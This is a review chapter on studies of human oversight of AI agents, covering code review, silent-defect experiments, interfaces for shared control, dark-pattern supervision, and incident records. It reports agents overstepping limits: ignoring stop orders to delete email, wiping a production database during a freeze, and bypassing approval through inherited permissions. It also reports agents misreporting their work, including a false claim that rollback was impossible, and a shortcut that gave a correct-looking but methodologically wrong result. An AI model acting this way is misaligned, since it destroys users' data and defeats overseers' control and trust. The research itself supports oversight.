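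*Habituation at the Gate* acknowledges that it has no direct measure of code quality over time and can't establish a cause. Other researchers have measured quality in the same collection, with mixed results. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests for 30 days and found that later changes corrected 3.7% of agents' requests and 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, agents' requests were about 1.6 times as likely to be corrected.

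Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, instead counted reverts, meaning merged changes that a project later undid, over 90 days. Projects reverted 11.5% of human pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 6.1% of Codex's, while the rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the human rate. Codex had the lowest revert rate of the five agents in Kraishan's study but the highest fix rate in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Differences in the projects and kinds of task each agent worked on may explain part of this contrast, but it also shows that findings about code quality can depend on what a researcher counts.

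Both studies compare agents with people over the whole period, so neither shows whether agents' code improved between a reviewer's early and late reviews. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, divided each project's history with agents into four equal periods and found that the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged stayed fairly stable. This doesn't support the idea that agents improved greatly, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because merging a pull request is a different decision from approving it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review.

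### The wording of reviewers' comments

Reviewers who are losing interest might write vaguer comments before their decisions change, which could let software warn a team in time. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested this idea in September on the same 11,429 reviews. Yu and Liu also worked on the June study, so the new study extends it rather than independently replicating it.

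The researchers examined 10,104 inline comments with four measures: the variety of the vocabulary, how predictable the words were, how often a comment referred to specific pieces of code, and whether it asked a question or proposed a change. None of the four declined steadily as reviewers gained experience, and comments stayed at roughly 17 or 18 words. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as specific as before. This could mean that they were reading fewer requests closely or that they were finding fewer faults.

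Yu and colleagues did find a change when they used sentence embeddings, which turn each comment into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings lie close together. A reviewer's late comments lay further from her early ones than they would have if she had written the same comments in random order. But people's comments changed in different directions, and the change need not involve carelessness, because a reviewer who moves to another part of a project will write about different things.

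The method is weak as an alarm. A program that used the embeddings to tell late comments from early ones scored 0.74 on F1, a common measure of accuracy, compared with 0.71 for labelling every comment "late". Shifts in approval also tended to come before shifts in how technical the comments were, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. A reviewer has therefore usually begun approving more by the time the wording changes, if it changes at all. Yu and colleagues say the cleanest test of whether that matters is the defect rate after merging, which their data do not include.

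### Defects that pass the tests

In a laboratory, researchers can plant the defects, so they know which code is wrong. In October, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) published such an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, after interviewing 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted AI's work without much checking.

Interviewees checked less when a task mattered little, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well so far. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only later that they hadn't really been evaluating the output. They could be busy answering the agent's questions and asking for fixes, yet judge the work only by whether the program ran. An obvious error could restore their attention. One interviewee said a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

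The researchers then designed an experiment to compare silent defects in code with visible failures. The 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python programming skill as intermediate, completed six short tasks with a programming agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a visible failure for the third, in an order that varied between participants. Code with a silent defect passed the task's tests but broke one of its written requirements. Code with a visible failure failed the tests, and a comment pointed to the problem.

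Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions. After the first round, they saw how well their three solutions had performed.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures because they couldn't move on until the tests passed. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result and handed in wrong code in the other 43 cases, an overreliance rate of 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they missed.

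Few participants simply accepted the code. According to the logs, they did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| What the participant did | Cases | Defect fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 | No |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | No |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 | No |
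| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 | No |
| Recognised the defect but didn't repair it | 4 | No |
| Targeted the right risk and repaired the defect | 26 | Yes |
| Found and repaired the defect without a targeted test | 2 | Yes |

One of the tasks shows why general checks fail. The program had to add up a member's approved charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not expose this error. Testing a cancelled charge seems sensible, but it would not expose the error either. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, the participant has to ask specifically how the code might mishandle refunds.

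Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. This looks like verification, but it can help only if the person knows what the tests cover and can interpret the results. In five cases, participants misread the evidence on their screens.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but part of that gap is the time it takes to repair a defect.

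Detection rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to check in the second round, but more of them recognised the defect. They had seen their own results by then, and one said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Practice may have helped too. If seeing their results was the reason, reviewers who regularly learned which of their approvals had gone wrong might also improve, though reviewers on GitHub may find out late or not at all.

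The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, because the second figure comes from only six people and because, overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one.

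The overall detection rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 9 of 12 in the refund task, but only 1 of 12 in a task where the agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The tasks were also short and had no consequences, and some participants said they would check more carefully if the stakes were higher. On the other hand, two thirds of the tasks contained an error, far more than most people meet in their daily work, so participants had good reason to become suspicious. The experiment shows that confident people miss defects despite checking, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on real projects.

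### A correct number from the wrong method

A person who knows a program's requirements can at least write a test that exposes a defect, but in scientific work a correct result may still be unacceptable because of how the agent reached it. Passi and Singh observed such a case in a computational biology laboratory during fieldwork for Data & Society, a research institute.

The laboratory was testing whether agents could carry out ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent received data from videos of fruit flies exposed to a small light and had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The laboratory's method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent produced a tidy file whose values fell within the range the researchers had set for a correct answer.

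When the team reviewed how the agent had worked, they found that it had skipped the calculation for each fly. Instead, it had used one fly with a lot of labelled data to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 3, and an agent that measures only the middle fly also reports 3. If it measures only the fastest fly in the next recording, it reports 5, even if the average is still 3. Checking only the first answer would not reveal the mistake, and the team might then trust the agent with recordings for which they had no correct answer. Measuring a single fly also doesn't show how much the flies differ, which a biologist needs to know before drawing a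 conclusion about the group.

Passi and Singh chose this episode to show why an audit must cover the method as well as the result, so it doesn't show how common such shortcuts are. The team was also unusually well placed to catch the shortcut, because its purpose was to find out how agents fail and its members knew the proper method. A scientist who had delegated the analysis to save time would have had less reason to check how the agent arrived at a plausible number.

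### How developers oversee agents

Reviewing finished work is only one part of how experienced users oversee agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June 2026, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used programming agents at least weekly, and most did so daily. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and Passi is also an author of the fieldwork on the fruit flies. The researchers asked about each stage of an agent's run and found four forms of oversight: monitoring, review afterwards, and two kinds of steering.

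| Form of oversight | What developers do | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Set permissions, forbid actions, write standing instructions | They know little about how the agent works and feel they have little control |
| Planning with the agent | Draft a plan together, split the task into small parts, supply pieces of code | They can't tell how much detail the agent needs |
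| Monitoring during the run | Glance at logs, stop the agent if it takes unusually long | The agent's account of its work can be wrong, and corrections midway often fail |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes, run tests, ask for repairs | They didn't write the code, and each repair may require a fresh review |

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored an agent while it worked. The researchers suggest that careful planning made monitoring less necessary, because small tasks finish quickly and are easier to test. The developers talked most about reviewing the work afterwards, and how much effort they put into this depended on the purpose of the code. One developer read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because coworkers relied on that developer to know how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent run freely on a prototype for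 a demonstration.

The main difficulty for developers is understanding code they didn't write. One developer spent a long time looking for where to make a very small change, such as a different font size. When an agent fixes one fault, it may also change other parts of the code, so a developer who wants to be sure has to reread all of it.

### Shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rely on four shortcuts to cope with reviewing agents' work. They treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct, and an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did. They skim outputs and summaries for anything that looks odd. In areas they don't know well, they trust the agent.

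Relying on tests saves the most reading, but some of the developers recognized that it only moves the problem from the code to the tests. One argued that people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure that these captured everything the product needed. Tests that fall short of that standard can miss defects like the silent ones in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. A test can also pass by chance. An engineer in *Who Approved This?* described a pass in the project's automatic checks as "green by luck" after the same test failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer.

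A plan takes much less time to read than the code, and developers who drafted it with the agent already know it well. But it records only what the agent intended to do, not what it did. In the fruit fly case, a plan to "compare average speeds with the light on and off" would have looked right, and the agent would still have measured only one fly. Summaries written after the work can also be wrong. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that agents occasionally misdescribe their own changes in pull requests. A reviewer who skims the summary and finds that it matches the plan still hasn't checked the code.

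Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that developers settle for these good-enough reviews because nobody can follow everything an agent does, not because they are lazy. They say researchers should work out which shortcuts are safe. All four may be safe for a prototype that its author will throw away. The interviews can't show how many errors each shortcut lets through, because the researchers recorded what developers said they did and didn't examine their code.

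Trust in unfamiliar areas is the hardest of the four to defend. One developer released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes. In the silent-defect experiment, the least skilled programmers found the fewest defects but were not correspondingly less confident. Agents are especially useful to people who lack the skill to do a task themselves, but those people are also the least able to judge whether the agent has done it properly.

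## Watching an agent at work and stopping it

When an agent's actions take effect immediately, as when it deletes email or changes a live database, reviewing the finished work is too late. The user has to notice the problem during the run and stop the agent. Experienced Claude Code users seem to rely on this approach, since they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. This approach failed in two well-known incidents, even though both users had told the agent in advance not to act.

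### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. The agent ran on a Mac mini in her home, and she directed it through a chat app on her phone. It could run shell commands, including ones that searched her Gmail and moved messages to the trash.

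She had tried this for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old email in other accounts when she asked it to check her personal inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began clearing the inbox without showing her any suggestions. A screenshot that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog gives the times of her messages:

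- **6:00 p.m.:** she asks what is going on and what the agent is doing.
- **6:01 p.m.:** "Do not do that"
- **6:02 p.m.:** "Stop don't do anything"
- **6:03 p.m.:** "STOP OPENCLAW"

The agent kept issuing commands throughout. One contained a note about a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut down every process there, which ended the deletions.

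She said this happened because the agent had lost her instruction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. This window holds the conversation and everything the agent reads. Suppose it holds 100,000 words and the average email is 200 words long. A test inbox of 50 emails takes up 10,000 words, so the user's instruction stays in the window word for word. An inbox of 5,000 emails would take up a million words, so the software has to keep replacing earlier text with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. If the summary includes the task but leaves out "wait for my approval", the agent continues the task without waiting.

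This would also explain why testing on a small inbox didn't expose the problem. A small inbox never fills the context window, so in weeks of successful use Yue never saw what the agent would do after compaction. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident.

Yue's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction and models often describe their own behaviour wrongly. There may also have been another cause. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw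 AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out.

It is also unclear how many emails Yue lost. The agent said it had trashed and archived hundreds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of incidents involving agents, describes more than 200 emails as irreversibly deleted. But Gmail keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, and archiving a message doesn't delete it. Unless the agent also emptied the trash, Yue could probably have restored most of the emails. Neither Hindustan Times nor Tom's Hardware reports whether she did.

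Yue's attempts to stop the agent may have failed because of their wording. Commenters told her that OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a command and ends the run itself instead of leaving the decision to the model. Later in February, OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run, and its current list contains all three orders Yue typed. The release notes don't mention her, but the match suggests that the software had passed her orders to the model as ordinary conversation.

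A longer list still helps only a user who types one of the listed phrases as a separate message, and "Stop deleting my email" isn't one of them. The documentation tells users to ask the agent to end any command it has left running in the background, so stopping that command again depends on the model.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a programming agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent several times to change nothing. But the agent could still access the production database, which held the application's live data, and run commands that would destroy it.

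The agent deleted the database during a code freeze, and Lemkin learned of this only afterwards, too late to stop it. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's report: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze."

Lemkin wrote on X that the agent then told him it was impossible to roll the database back to an earlier state. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data or started to rebuild it by hand. A user in this position needs a way to check the backups without relying on the agent.

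Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production databases, so an agent working on an application would not touch its live data. It also promised a mode in which users could discuss plans with the agent without letting it change anything.

### Instructions and enforced limits

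Yue and Lemkin had both given clear orders, but only as text for a model to take into account. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt arrives through the same channel as the task, so the agent weighs it against its other instructions. With an enforced limit, other software blocks the action regardless of what the model remembers or decides.

| Limit | What applies it | How it can fail |
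|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the conversation | The model, while the text is in its context window | Compaction removes it, or the model gives the task more weight |
| Rule in a memory file | The model, each time it reads the file | The model reads the rule and breaks it |
| Approval check on commands | Software on the computer that runs them | The user's settings are too loose, or she approves without reading |
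| Restricted access to an account | The email or database service | The agent's credentials allow more than the user thinks |

After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a memory file. Tom's Hardware notes that such a file survives compaction, which makes it safer than an instruction in the chat. But Yue's agent said it had remembered the rule and broken it anyway, and a memory file would not have prevented that.

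OpenClaw can also enforce limits. According to its documentation, it checks approval rules on the computer where the commands run and, by default, refuses a command that needs approval if it can't show a prompt. If Yue had required approval for commands that trash mail, it would not have mattered whether her instruction survived compaction. The accounts of her case don't mention how she set these rules.

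An enforced limit protects only against what it covers. Wang and colleagues describe a programming agent that deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token issued for managing internet domains, but the token also allowed it to delete production data.

Amazon required two people to approve changes to its production systems. In December 2025 its Kiro agent bypassed this rule while fixing a bug, because it had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions. It deleted and recreated part of the system, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon's engineers misjudged what the agent's credentials allowed, and people who connect an agent to a personal email account are unlikely to judge this better.

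### Seeing the problem, having a control and having time

Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents for agents, and kept 695 incidents in which something went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, and a single incident can involve several. They also divided the incidents by autonomy. In 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each contribution the AI made, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the system took the lead and people mostly delegated, approved or observed.

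Four of the 12 kinds concern watching and stopping:

| Failure | What the person lacks | Example | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | A view of what the agent is doing, has done or will do | While tidying a desktop, Claude Cowork removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | An easy way to pause, redirect or restrict the agent | Replit's agent ignored the freeze | 45 | 36 |
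| No timely intervention | Time to act before the harm occurs | An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention | A stop or handover that works when she tries it | Yue's agent ignored her messages | 25 | 17 |

Each of these failures needs a different remedy. The owner of the photographs couldn't see which files the agent was removing, so a clear list might have saved the photographs. A list would not have helped PocketOS, because nobody could have read it and reacted within nine seconds. Yue could see the agent's commands on her phone and had at least three minutes to react, but she needed a working way to stop the agent.

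Of the 60 cases in which control returned too late, 54 involved high autonomy, although high-autonomy incidents make up only about a third of the collection. This is to be expected, since an agent that takes many steps between contacts with its user can complete a harmful one before the user checks. Wang and colleagues caution that the counts reflect what people reported publicly, and they draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so some of the contrast may reflect differences between older and newer products.

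The researchers also found that few products offer any option between running fully and shutting down, and that people who regained control often did so without using the product's own controls. Yue had to run to her computer. In Germany, an Amazon Alexa speaker blasted music in a man's flat at two in the morning. He couldn't turn it off from his phone, and police entered the flat to unplug it.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

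A supervisor with a working stop control still has to recognise when to use it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices against their own interests. A common example is a pre-ticked box that gives a website permission to share the visitor's data.

The researchers built 16 websites that resembled online shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern. They first ran six agents on the sites without supervision. Several failed to avoid the manipulation even after noticing it. For example, two noticed that a box for sharing information was already ticked but left it ticked because they could finish the task without changing it. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

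In the second part, 22 people each completed eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. When supervising, they watched a recording of Operator at work, with its plan in a text panel beside the recording. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or skip the rest if they disagreed. Nobody told them that the study was about manipulation.

Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation in 85% of cases when supervising an agent, up from 72% when working alone. The rate rose for ten patterns, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, which counts the four ties as improvements.

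Some of this gain is probably due to the agent rather than its supervisors. Supervised runs succeeded 98% of the time on average for the 11 patterns that Operator had avoided by itself, and the supervisors had little to correct. The five patterns on which Operator had stopped to ask are a better test of the supervisors, who did worst on those five.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
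|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

Supervisors avoided these five patterns 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Supervision helped with most of the patterns, but nearly half of the manipulations still succeeded. Only about 11 people encountered each pattern in each condition, so one or two people could account for the drop for registration.

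Many supervisors also avoided manipulation by ending a task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This kept them safe even when they hadn't recognised the manipulation, but on ordinary websites the same caution would stop many harmless runs.

Supervisors also had to divide their attention between following the agent, working out its reasons and reading the page. People said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which the supervisor follows the agent's path and overlooks the rest of the page. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people said they switched between the recording and the text and often missed actions as they did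 so. Thirteen had to guess at the agent's reasons, including one who assumed it had picked the cheapest product.

The difference in awareness is small, and the recordings may explain part of it, because a supervisor watching a video can't scroll down or open another page. Recordings also made the job easier in one way, because nothing could happen while a participant paused to think, as it could for Yue. The agents in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising manipulation.

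### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code without limits set by people. They compared the benefits and risks of agents at several levels of autonomy and concluded that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. Safety concerns them most, because safety failures can kill people. They prefer agents over which people keep some control.

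The incident study partly supports this argument. Wang and colleagues found all 12 kinds of failure at both levels of autonomy, so keeping a person involved at every step doesn't eliminate any of them. But failures at low autonomy were often wrong or offensive outputs that someone could still ignore or correct, while failures at high autonomy were more often actions that nobody could undo or that harmed people who had never used the agent.

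The main objection is that supervision uses up the time an agent is meant to save. Suppose a task takes a person 30 minutes by hand and an agent 20. A user who watches the whole run saves 10 minutes, while one who looks in for two minutes saves 28. Watching the whole run may not be much safer, either, if the user's attention drifts. Practitioners make the same complaint about permission prompts. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues were glad to hand over tedious work such as filling in forms, but they wanted to keep the important decisions, especially those about money.

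This objection counts against demanding constant watching, but Mitchell and her coauthors can oppose full autonomy without demanding it. People can also keep control by restricting what an agent can do. An agent that can't reach the production database, for example, needs less watching. When a journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. Wang and colleagues note that an agent able only to report would have given him a list. That was all he had asked for, and he wouldn't have had to watch the agent to prevent a purchase.

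It is harder to decide which agents the argument rules out. OpenClaw and Replit's agent could both write and run code, but each had a user in charge who had told it to wait, so in principle neither was fully autonomous. But the users' only control was their instructions, which the agents did not follow. A rule against full autonomy would therefore have to be based on the limits the software enforces, since users can tell almost any agent to ask first.

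Restricting access also can't remove the risk when the risky action is the purpose of the task. An agent that clears out an inbox must eventually be able to delete email. But Yue had asked for suggestions first, and the agent only needed to read her mail to make them. She could have given it permission to delete after seeing the list.

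## Magentic-UI and interfaces for shared control

Microsoft Research built Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype in which user and agent share control of a task, to explore options between letting an agent run freely and shutting it down. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025) describes how the software treats the user as one member of a team of agents. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes a plan and assigns each step to an agent that browses the web, one that writes code, one that handles files, or the user. In later tests, several of the same researchers found that people often don't notice when such an agent goes wrong.

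### Buying museum tickets

Suppose a user asks Magentic-UI to buy Saturday tickets to a museum for two adults and a five-year-old. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question, such as which Saturday she means. It then shows her a short plan in plain English and waits for her to accept it. She changes the first step from "Search for museum tickets" to "Go to the museum's official website" because she doesn't want to buy from a reseller. Mozannar and colleagues call this stage co-planning. Misunderstandings are easiest to correct at this point, before the system starts a run that can last from a few minutes to several hours.

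Once she accepts the plan, one half of the screen lists the agent's actions and the other shows the browser it controls. She can take over the browser at any time, for example to pick a morning slot, and then let the agent continue. The agent can also ask her to step in, perhaps to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. It is instructed to try everything else before interrupting her.

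An "action guard" decides which actions need the user's approval. The developers sorted all actions into three groups. Scrolling and other harmless actions go ahead without approval, and actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need it. Clicking a button could be either, so a language model judges each click. It should let "Next page" through and stop at "Pay now". As in Claude Code's auto mode, the user depends on a model to recognise risky actions.

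Meanwhile, she can start other tasks, and a red dot marks any that need her. At the end she gets a written answer, which she can check by opening individual steps, looking at screenshots or asking follow-up questions. If the agent chose tickets for Sunday and she approved the payment without noticing, she has to find the mistake during this check.

Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user to estimate how much human help could add. On 162 questions from GAIA, a set of research puzzles for AI systems, Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly by itself. With a simulated user who had a human-written solution plan for each question, it answered 51.9% correctly, though it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. The simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Because the simulated user never had to notice that a finished answer was wrong, the test provides very little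 evidence about oversight, though it does show how much a well-informed person can contribute when asked.

### Missed errors in three everyday tasks

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 employees of a large technology company running three tasks at the same time in Magentic-UI. All the participants were familiar with AI agents, but none had used Magentic-UI before. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. The researchers then checked whether the person and agent together had completed the task correctly, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

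| Task | Failed attempts | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the basket held two |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the remaining recipes |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a youth price it couldn't find |

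People working with an agent failed in 16 of 31 attempts. No one did the tasks alone for comparison, so the study can't show whether working together helped.

The aquarium task shows that small errors can decide the outcome. The agent estimated the youth price in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. The agent had mentioned this assumption to one, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

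For the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed the opposite. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website requires residents to tick a box. The agent seems to have made whichever assumption took less work. A user who checked only the arithmetic would have found no error in either case.

Co-planning can't settle a question like this if neither the user nor the agent anticipates it. People also changed their minds about what they wanted. Some added items to an order after seeing the menu, and one received five of six recipes and considered that good enough. Accepting an incomplete answer isn't overreliance if the user knows it is incomplete and doesn't mind.

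Others noticed a warning sign and carried on, including one participant who saw that the agent hadn't taken its prices from the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it. Participants also disagreed about how often the agent should ask for approval. Mozannar and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same group of 12, report that half thought it unnecessary to approve putting an item in a basket, while two wanted more approvals than were strictly needed. Several wanted a third option besides yes and no, so they could tell the agent what to do instead.

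### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three kinds of summary:

- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's main steps in order.
- **Citation:** a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of requirements the answer must meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

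For the museum tickets, "the tickets are for Saturday" would be a requirement and "the family lives outside the state" an assumption.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. The researchers had prepared the summaries by hand, and participants could still open the full trace. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

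| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best on wrong answers but took the longest. However, each summary was tested with a different set of three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The times also include the time participants spent thinking aloud.

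People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But an agent can follow sensible steps and still get one wrong, for example by reading the wrong row of a price list.

Some invented numbers show how little a sensible process proves. Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 answers are right. The process looks sensible for 57 of the right answers and 36 of the 40 wrong ones. If a user sees a sensible process, the chance that the answer is right is

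57 ÷ (57 + 36) ≈ 61%.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right before a user reviews the agent's process. A process that looks normal barely changes that chance, but she feels that she has checked the answer. An odd process is more informative. If it occurs with three right answers and four wrong ones, the chance falls to 43%. Participants did catch some errors this way, for example by noticing that the agent had skipped one of the criteria. Reviewing the process can therefore give a user good grounds for rejecting an answer, but only weak grounds for accepting one.

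Because the specification left out the process, some participants couldn't tell how the pieces fitted together, and one described the context as "very torn apart". A tick beside "the tickets are for Saturday" doesn't show which page the agent used, or whether an earlier mistake invalidates the rest. Participants turned to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. This extra reading may explain why they took longer and found more errors with the specification.

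### A faster check with the same errors missed

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the specification with the full trace in a new interface. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant passage and screenshot, which the researchers had highlighted by hand.

Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web. These counts are calculated from the published figures.

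| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the whole gain came from two right answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary trace. With each interface, they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 46%.

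The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual results are spread. It also includes a small correction, because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For the time taken to catch an error, the calculation is

(229.6 − 270.8) ÷ 61.7 × 0.97 ≈ −0.65.

The minus sign means participants were faster with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, and the effect on confidence when participants missed an error was 0.85.

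With so few participants, all three estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals give the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data:

| Outcome | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time to catch an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new interface may have made participants much faster at catching errors or slightly slower. It may also have made them noticeably more or less accurate, so finding no meaningful gain doesn't prove there is none. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. It compares 11 missed errors with 11 others, and these 22 judgements came from only 12 people, so some people must have contributed more than one. The calculation treats the judgements as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.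 A study of this size can show how people go wrong and suggest what to test next, but it can't measure an effect precisely. Halving the width of the intervals would take roughly four times as many participants.

If the change in confidence is real, it matters more than the time saved. With the ordinary trace, participants were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so they could have used their doubts to decide which answers to recheck. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. Programmers who missed silent defects in an agent's code were similarly confident.

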